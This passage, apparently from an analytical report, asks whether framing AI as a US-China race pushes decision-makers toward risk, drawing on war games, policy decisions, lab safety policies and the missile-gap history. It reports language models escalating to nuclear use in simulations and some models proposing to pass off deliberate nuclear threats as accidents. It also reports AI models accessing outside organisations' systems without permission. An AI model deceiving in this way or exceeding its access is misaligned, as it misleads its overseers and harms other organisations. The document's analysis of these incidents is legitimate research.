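In the second half, the president used the system regardless of what the team had advised. An American destroyer fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. All the teams learned that the system had not performed as intended. Some teams then read that China was asserting control over the seas and airspace around Taiwan, while others read that it had called for calm and withdrawn its boats.

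China's posture had a detectable effect on what the experts chose, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The teams' own dispositions also seem to have mattered, since 94 per cent of those that chose aggressive options in the first half also chose them in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that first chose de-escalatory options. Both figures are high partly because Lamparth and colleagues classed all but two of the second-half options as aggressive, including gathering intelligence.

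The result on accuracy is surprising, because the less accurate system made at least five times as many mistakes at the midpoint of each range (22.5 per cent against 3). The small sample may explain it. If the teams were evenly divided, each comparison had about 24 teams on each side, and would miss an increase from 50 to 75 per cent in the share choosing an option slightly more than half the time. But the result also fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people deferred to an AI adviser almost as readily when its testing was unfinished. Decision-makers may pay less attention to stated reliability than the theory of perceived control assumes.

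The game closely resembles the warship example in the discussion of deterrence, but the experts played the side whose weapon had fired, and they knew it was an accident. The Chinese side had to guess, and the designers wrote its response in advance. The game therefore tested how much Americans trust their own weapon. It did not test how either country would react to a rival's weapon that it did not trust. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer exercise in which players again took American roles, this time as the president's senior security advisers in a "robot insurgency" scenario that was run four times.

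Designers could test beliefs about a rival's control over its systems by having the experts play Chinese officials after the same shooting. They could vary what the players know about how often the American system misfires.

### Language models as players

Only research on how people act when they doubt a machine is relevant to perceived control. A language model that recommends attacking when asked for advice is dangerous if leaders listen to it, but its recommendation is not evidence of what Chinese or American commanders believe about each other's weapons.

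Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of experts in the same crisis. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The GPT-3.5 teams chose 16 of the 21 options about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for the GPT-4 teams and 9 for the GPT-4o teams. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o teams were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets while a person decided whether to fire. The simulated experts hardly ever disagreed with each other. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices.

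Another comparison from the same year, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), had the opposite result. An AI-run American security council was more cautious than a human one, and China invaded Taiwan. China backed down against the human council, which sent ships through a Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. There was only one outcome for each council, so the difference may be luck, but the more aggressive adviser is not always the one that leads to war.

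Newer models have produced more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then chose its actual move without seeing the opponent's choice. Its options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession. After nuclear-level moves, including threats, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once.

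GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the other differences.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told that this had happened. Accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Some models tried to exploit their accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that one had opened a "'madman' window" because its rival might now think it unpredictable, and Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Passing off deliberate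 threats as accidents makes real accidents harder to excuse, though the models may only have been repeating ideas from books about nuclear strategy.

Payne's simulated crises had no human players, so they don't show whether human leaders would have escalated less under the same rules. They also don't meet Schneider's definition of a war game. A critique in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that such simulations help researchers understand language models but reveal little about nuclear crises that humans control. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* defends them as a way to explore how crises might unfold, provided people keep the final judgement. Both views seem right, since a simulation can suggest a danger that planners had missed without showing that human leaders would act as the models did.

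The results also do not mean that AI is about to start a war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will probably never let machines decide on a nuclear launch. A model could still do harm as an adviser, particularly if its advice is cautious in exercises but aggressive when a deadline approaches.

Researchers do not yet know why models escalate, League and Dawson (2026) concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after AI players acted out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The design of the games may be part of the reason. Each of Payne's games ended with a winner, which gives players little reason to concede. It will be hard to tell whether models tend to escalate or are responding to the rules until someone runs the same crisis with rules that reward a settlement.

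### None of these games varied race framing

The designers of these games never kept the competition the same while changing whether players heard it described as a race. Intelligence Rising is about a race from the first turn, and its teams have victory conditions. RAND's players began as rivals in an armed confrontation. The games are therefore evidence about racing and conflict, but they don't show how much race framing adds.

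Among the games with human players, Lamparth and colleagues' comes closest to testing race framing, because it varied China's posture between two versions. In the more hostile version, the experts read about a secret speech in which Xi Jinping said the time was ripe to take Taiwan. The speech could have changed how they saw the rivalry, as race framing might. But China also behaved differently in the two versions, so the experts may have been responding only to its actions.

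Lamparth and colleagues removed the president's three priorities from the briefing for the language models, but did not try the same change on the experts. GPT-3.5 was about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels with the priorities than without them, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The wording of a briefing can therefore affect a model's advice, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one intended.

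## How race framing has been used in decisions on AI

Records of real decisions avoid one weakness of war games, because officials and executives have to live with the consequences of what they choose. But they are poor evidence of motive, because nobody can rerun a decision without the race framing. Researchers can still ask whether decision-makers gave competition with China as their reason, whether their other motives would have led to the same decision, and whether anyone accepted more risk as a result.

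### How the framing spread

After China's State Council published its AI plan in 2017, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Companies soon began using the idea themselves. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying about a scandal unrelated to China, in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data.

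In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of fivefold. The department would probably have increased its spending anyway because the technology was improving fast.

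The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials' general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before DeepSeek released R1. This sequence gives the critics some support, because the talk about China came first and no sudden Chinese advance explains it. But the controls were meant to slow China down, and they did not require American developers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

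By the end of Biden's term, his senior officials seem to have believed in the race completely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with these officials came back to China, and that they calculated every risk to keep China from winning. Officials speaking anonymously have less reason to posture than politicians at a hearing, so this is fairly good evidence of what they thought. Yet the same administration had imposed safety reporting requirements on AI companies in October 2023 and kept them until it left office 15 months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Biden, in his farewell address, insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, but also warned of new threats unless safeguards were in place.

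*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Trump White House in 2025, begins by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this to the space race. The plan calls for removing regulation that hinders AI companies and for steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. It also calls for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for testing the most advanced models for national security risks.

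Much of this history comes from the Transformer article by Yi-Ling Liu, who based it largely on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 preprint she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The two works therefore count as one source. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's approach and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu's criticism of the funder's circle makes her account somewhat more credible, but that circle also tends to favour the safety measures whose defeat she regrets.

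The article quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying it is an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. The evidence from the main decisions is more mixed.

| Decision | Was China the reason given? | Other possible motives | Did risk rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Yes | Few that would have been enough | Not directly |
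| Veto of California's SB 1047, 2024 | By lobbyists, not by the governor | Industry opposition, flaws in the bill | A testing requirement never took effect |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, 2025 | Partly, and mostly afterwards | A party promise | A reporting requirement ended |
| Postponement of a model-review order, May 2026 | Yes | Lobbying, dislike of regulation | Slightly at most |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | A race, but without naming China | Impatience with bureaucracy | Yes, on paper |
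| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | No | Authority over suppliers | Two limits on use disappeared |
| Laboratories' safety policies, 2025 and 2026 | No, other developers | Commercial rivalry | Only if a company uses the new latitude |

### Chips denied and chips sold

Race framing gives little guidance on whether to sell chips to China, because the answer depends on what winning means. Biden's advisers increasingly thought that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. On that view, every advanced chip that reaches China is a loss. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. If AGI is not about to decide the race, winning can mean spreading American technology, which is how David Sacks defined it. He added that selling chips to China would give the country less reason to make its own.

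Companies with a commercial stake argued on both sides. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted them tightened. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change of policy partly to American technology companies that had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls. It also argues that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

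The White House's plan recommended selling American AI to allies but denying advanced computing power to adversaries, so the later decision to allow H200 exports to China went against the plan. Officials can use race framing to justify both withholding the chips and exporting them, so the framing does not determine either policy.

Race framing could still limit the options that officials consider. Both camps were arguing about how to beat China, and a mutual limit on development was not among the choices. There is also some evidence, though thin, of an effect abroad. Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan, and heard a Chinese participant complain that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That single remark fits the loop that Arbel and Tokson fear.

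### Civil regulation

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost instead of the danger of their uses. The lobbying about China may have influenced him, but he had enough reason to veto the bill without it, since several of the companies that opposed the bill were among the state's most important. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies.

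Opponents of regulation have used China in more than one way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry. One of them, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, agreed that something had to be done but cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. His argument that America should not resemble China is in tension with the argument that China will overtake a regulated America, because China is a less frightening competitor if it regulates AI heavily.

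Competition with China is not needed to explain Trump's decision to repeal Biden's AI order in January 2025, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer. It ended the order's reporting requirement, so the government knew less about the most advanced models, though this does not show that developers tested them less. In the Action Plan, the White House justified deregulation by the need to keep America's lead. It also quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that heavy regulation would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology, an argument that does not depend on competition with China.

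The clearest case of an official citing the race as a reason for a decision came on 21 May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary system under which developers could let the government examine new models before release. He called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

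According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on the industry's fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead, although the draft explicitly ruled out licensing. One source gave the simpler explanation that Trump "just hates regulation". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) also credits lobbying. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

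Trump then signed a version of the order on 2 June. China's position cannot have changed much in those 12 days, and he was still talking about the race. His stated reason was therefore not enough to stop the order for long, and looks more like one argument in a struggle between advisers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and more than 60 of Trump's political allies, led by Steve Bannon, had asked for compulsory testing.

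The race argument may have affected the order's terms. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote of a 90-day window before release, whereas Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the signed order provides for up to 30 days. If the American lead is about four months, as the gap between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's first reasoning models suggested, a 90-day wait would use up three-quarters of it and a 30-day wait a quarter. The objection to a long window therefore has some merit, but a developer can keep improving a model and using it for its own research while the government examines it, so a wait would reduce the lead by less than this calculation implies.

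The order also went further than the administration had gone before. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, citing the classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency will run. However, the Commerce Department had already signed testing agreements with several developers. The administration therefore had more oversight in place in June than in January, despite its commitment to winning the race.

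Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not end the United States' lead in AI. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If rules used up a tenth of American computing power, which would be a heavy burden, that advantage would fall from tenfold to ninefold. Someone can therefore believe that the United States is in an AI race with China and still favour regulation, as Biden did.

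### Safety policies in the laboratories

Two leading laboratories have revised their safety policies to account for what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests and protects its most capable models. The company can now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the danger had changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

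In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The revised policy no longer commits it to stop on its own. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

These policies are evidence of racing, since each company has tied its own caution to what competitors do. But they are poor evidence about race framing, because both refer to any competing developer, and the nearest competitors are American. The companies seem to talk about China mainly when they want something from the government. OpenAI's submission to the White House on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited it in support of every proposal, including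 faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Altman had apparently made the same appeal in 2017, when he told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

A conditional safety policy doesn't have to lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI's clause could help keep developers careful, as the threat of a rival speeding up does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if developers can see one another's safeguards. If they can't, a company that wrongly believes a rival has relaxed its safeguards may relax its own, and the rival may then respond by actually relaxing its safeguards. Race framing would make this mistake more likely by encouraging companies to assume the worst about a rival's conduct.

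The evidence that laboratories have accepted too much risk is stronger than the evidence that China was the reason. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident. On the day of the Times report, OpenAI was launching new products and reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Commercial pressure is enough to explain haste in such a company, though executives who constantly hear about China may feel that pressure more strongly.

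### The Pentagon's strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

Of these decisions, Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closest to showing race framing and accepted risk together. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" that the Department of War should eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth also ordered officials to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but set no comparable measure for accidents or malfunctions. An official who fields a system early will therefore look successful unless something goes badly wrong.

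The strategy's unclassified text does not mention China. Hegseth refers to a race, an AI arms race, adversaries and "the enemy", and sent a classified annex separately. Readers can guess which country he had in mind, but the strategy sets no target based on Chinese capabilities, so it would read the same if those capabilities were half as great. Other motives would also explain much of it. Hegseth presents existing procedures as left over from older technology and older forms of war, and many officials would want to cut procurement rules even without a rival.

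Official policy on safeguards changed while the race framing stayed the same. In the Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Pentagon to keep refining its responsible AI policies. Six months later, Hegseth titled his section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, which would prevent suppliers from imposing their own limits.

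This order led to the dispute with Anthropic, whose terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

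Amodei explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control them. He said he had offered to work with the department on making these systems more reliable, and that it had not accepted. He also pointed out that the department had threatened both to exclude Claude as a security risk and to compel Anthropic to supply it as essential to national security.

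Amodei's statement makes it hard to attribute the dispute to race framing. He began by affirming the importance of using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He and Hegseth both thought that the United States must stay ahead, but they drew opposite conclusions about how much unreliability to accept. They were divided over who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth wanted no supplier to have a veto over lawful military uses, a position that a defence secretary could hold even if China had no AI.

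In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would go to court and that the designation did not affect the vast majority of its customers. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company lost on 25 September in a two-to-one ruling. The majority found that the department had ample support for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk.

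The department has formally accepted more risk. It has declared that it accepts imperfect alignment, given officials the power to waive tests, and removed a supplier that would not let its model control autonomous weapons. There is no public count of malfunctions, so it is unclear whether the department's systems now malfunction more often. The declarations may affect stability even without accidents, because a Chinese officer who wonders whether an American drone is under control can now read that the department considers delay more dangerous than misalignment.

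### Restraint during the competition

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after The New York Times reported Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their agreement to restraint at the height of the competition suggests that race framing does not reliably push people to take more risk, since such agreements should be rare if it did.

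As Mascellino describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they gain access to outside systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor should assess the controls.
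- An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan objected to it because it doesn't limit speed. The recent hacking incidents gave the companies a good reason to promise better controls, whatever they thought about China. Still, the external auditor and the board committee could make it harder for executives to ignore warnings. Sacks treated the accord as a sign that the companies had accepted responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only a start.

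The proposals to pace AI development go further. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. In late November, as The Next Web reported, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, though he thought developers could easily game the measure.

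OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that beating China required almost everything on its list of requests, but by the end of 2026 its leaders were suggesting ways to go more slowly. Years of race talk had not stopped them from considering it, although their proposals commit them to nothing until others accept them, and a company near the front may like limits that make it harder for others to catch up. Such limits will be harder to apply to Chinese laboratories, and opponents will probably say so.

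### What the advocates of racing argue

Advocates of racing offer two arguments, which justify different amounts of haste. One is that a country that comes second loses nearly everything. If so, it would be rational to accept a good deal of risk to avoid coming second. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AGI would be a decisive strategic technology and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar programme to build computing power and energy supplies. The investor Marc Andreessen, writing against safety regulation, argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China would use it to achieve global dominance.

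The White House gave a milder reason for racing in the Action Plan, arguing that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country that comes second in a contest over standards still sells products, sets some of the rules and keeps its armed forces. In Tan's model, states are more patient when the loser keeps such a share. The official argument is therefore a weaker reason than Aschenbrenner's to accept catastrophic risk, although the two sound alike because both are phrased in terms of winning.

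Amodei has proposed something in between, an "entente strategy" in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront those that refused with a superior military. Ordinary Chinese citizens might gain a lot from such an offer, but the Chinese Communist Party would lose power. Its leaders would therefore still see the loser's share as close to zero, and would have strong reason to race if they took the plan seriously.

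Some of these advocates profited from the argument. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports critics' view that such narratives exaggerate Chinese capabilities and promote commercial interests. Those interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, though people also invest in what they sincerely believe.

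### Whether China is racing for general AI

Every version of the argument rests on the assumption that the rival wants the same thing, but Chinese policy documents give only slight support to the idea that China is racing for AGI. The AI+ Initiative focuses on spreading AI through existing industries to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI, but says only that the country will "explore" development paths for it. Even that may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Balavadze (2026), in *China's AI Strategy*, likewise describes a strategy of building infrastructure and spreading the technology.

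Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need. Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

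Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The companies' budgets are much smaller than their American competitors' budgets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

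However, low spending could mean either that China does not want to race for AGI or that it wants to but cannot. Chan says that export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese laboratories back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips. If these constraints explain the laboratories' restraint, they might abandon it if they had more chips and capital.

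Other evidence suggests a more competitive China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the race narrative largely a Western fiction, but it also cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel warning weakens Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about researchers moving freely between countries. In *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Rosen (2026) describes an intensifying race and reports a congressional chairman's warning of pervasive chip smuggling. Smuggling on that scale would suggest that Chinese buyers want more computing power than they can get legally.

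The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) goes further, asserting that Chinese developers have closed the gap with American ones at the Communist Party's behest and with its help. This need not contradict the preprint's picture of a government mainly interested in applications, because a government can push companies to build better models for factories and offices without aiming at AGI, and the models would improve in much the same way. A narrower gap therefore shows that China is competing, but not whether its goal is AGI.

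A middle position fits this evidence best. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real but considers the story of a decisive sprint to AGI incomplete. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, argues that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership. Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with limited resources, and their government has so far mostly supported other goals.

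Sales of advanced chips to China could help show whether it is racing for AGI. Laboratories that receive more computing power have to choose between training larger models and serving more customers. If Beijing directed most of the new chips to one or two laboratories for training, it would be hard to argue that China is not racing for AGI. If the chips mostly went to running applications for factories, hospitals and shops, the chip shortage would no longer explain China's low spending on AGI, and the government's stated priorities would look like its real ones.

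## What past arms races show

Earlier arms races make it possible to compare what each side believed about the other with what was true. This isn't yet possible for AI, because no AI race between great powers has ended. In two earlier races, Americans discovered that the rival they feared was far behind. If fear of the rival had been the main cause of their haste, they should have slowed down once they found out.

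### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. The supposed "missile gap" alarmed strategists because American bombers stood on exposed airfields, where a few hundred Soviet missiles might destroy most of them and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

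*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the missile forecasts to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, roughly the number they thought Moscow would need to attack its American targets. CIA analysts then worked out from the aircraft's tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the analysts concluded that it had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan, the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and applied it to ICBMs.

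In February 1960, the intelligence agencies approved an estimate with somewhat lower figures than before, which the State Department has since published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959). The table compares its forecasts with the true numbers, which analysts established later in the 1960s.

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
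|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had seen the first Soviet ICBM perform well in tests and assumed that Moscow would deploy it widely. But the missile was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. American analysts found no launch sites outside the test range, but as the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains, they did not take the lack of firm evidence to mean there were no missiles. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence but with different assumptions, and their ICBM forecasts were better.

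American satellites began returning usable photographs in August 1960, and Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky told the CIA in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the true figure. The United States had never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

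Several groups had reasons to believe in the missile gap. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would get most of the money. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to become president, received alarming figures from an executive at Convair, the company that made America's Atlas ICBM. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about mass-producing missiles, because he thought a weak country needed to look strong. The Arms Control Association cautions that the motives of the Air Force and the Democratic candidates are hard to establish, and both may well have believed what they said.

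### How much the belief explains

The controversy did lead the United States to take risks. President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because Moscow objected to them, but he resumed them under pressure to settle the question. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down and captured its pilot. This risk was unusual for an arms race because the flight was meant to find out whether the rival was really ahead. The Air Force also planned to keep some bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock makes accidents more likely.

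The belief also helps to explain why the American build-up began so quickly. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, describes faster production of Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, as the quickest way to close the gap. Kennedy ordered one speed-up on 30 January 1961 and announced another on 28 March. Between those dates, McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that the remark caused an uproar.

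Later decisions are much harder to attribute to the gap. On 23 September 1961, two days after the corrected estimate, McNamara's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961) recommended buying more missiles. He had circulated a draft in August, so the timing does not show that he ignored the new figures, but he did not withdraw the request. Major Smith's memorandum to General Taylor of 21 October lists what McNamara wanted for the next budget, including 150 Minuteman ICBMs and six Polaris submarines. McNamara's stated reason, which does not depend on a Soviet lead, was that the United States should be able to strike military targets if deterrence failed.

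Politics and fear of the future also mattered. General LeMay complained in a memorandum of 18 September 1961 that McNamara was asking for too little. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said that Kennedy later asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many missiles. By Naftali's account, McNamara answered that it would be politically dangerous to be caught behind if Moscow began a major programme. The worry had some basis, because according to even the corrected estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers.

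In a December 1963 memorandum to President Johnson, Gordon (1963) cited an analysis by McNamara's own department to question whether the country needed more than 950 Minutemen. The country still ended up with 1,000. Belief that a gap already existed therefore explains the hurry of 1957 to early 1961 fairly well, but the final size of the force poorly. It may still have affected that size indirectly, by creating programmes, contracts and expectations in Congress that were hard to reverse.

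### How the Soviet Union responded

Naftali argues that Washington made the rivalry more dangerous by the way it corrected the mistake. Instead of telling Khrushchev privately that it knew he was bluffing, it had the deputy defence secretary announce in a speech that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible, and decided to deter the Americans by putting pressure on them around the world. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he is right, the Soviet Union took more risks because it was behind and its rival knew it. This is relevant to the claim that a country's concerns depend on its relative position.

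It is less clear whether the American build-up caused the later Soviet one. Kaplan said at the same forum that the American build-up may have spurred Moscow to match it, but that others think Moscow would have built the missiles anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which is hawkish on nuclear forces, disputes the "action-reaction" account, in which American restraint would have ended the race. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that after the brief missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet offensive forces were too low.

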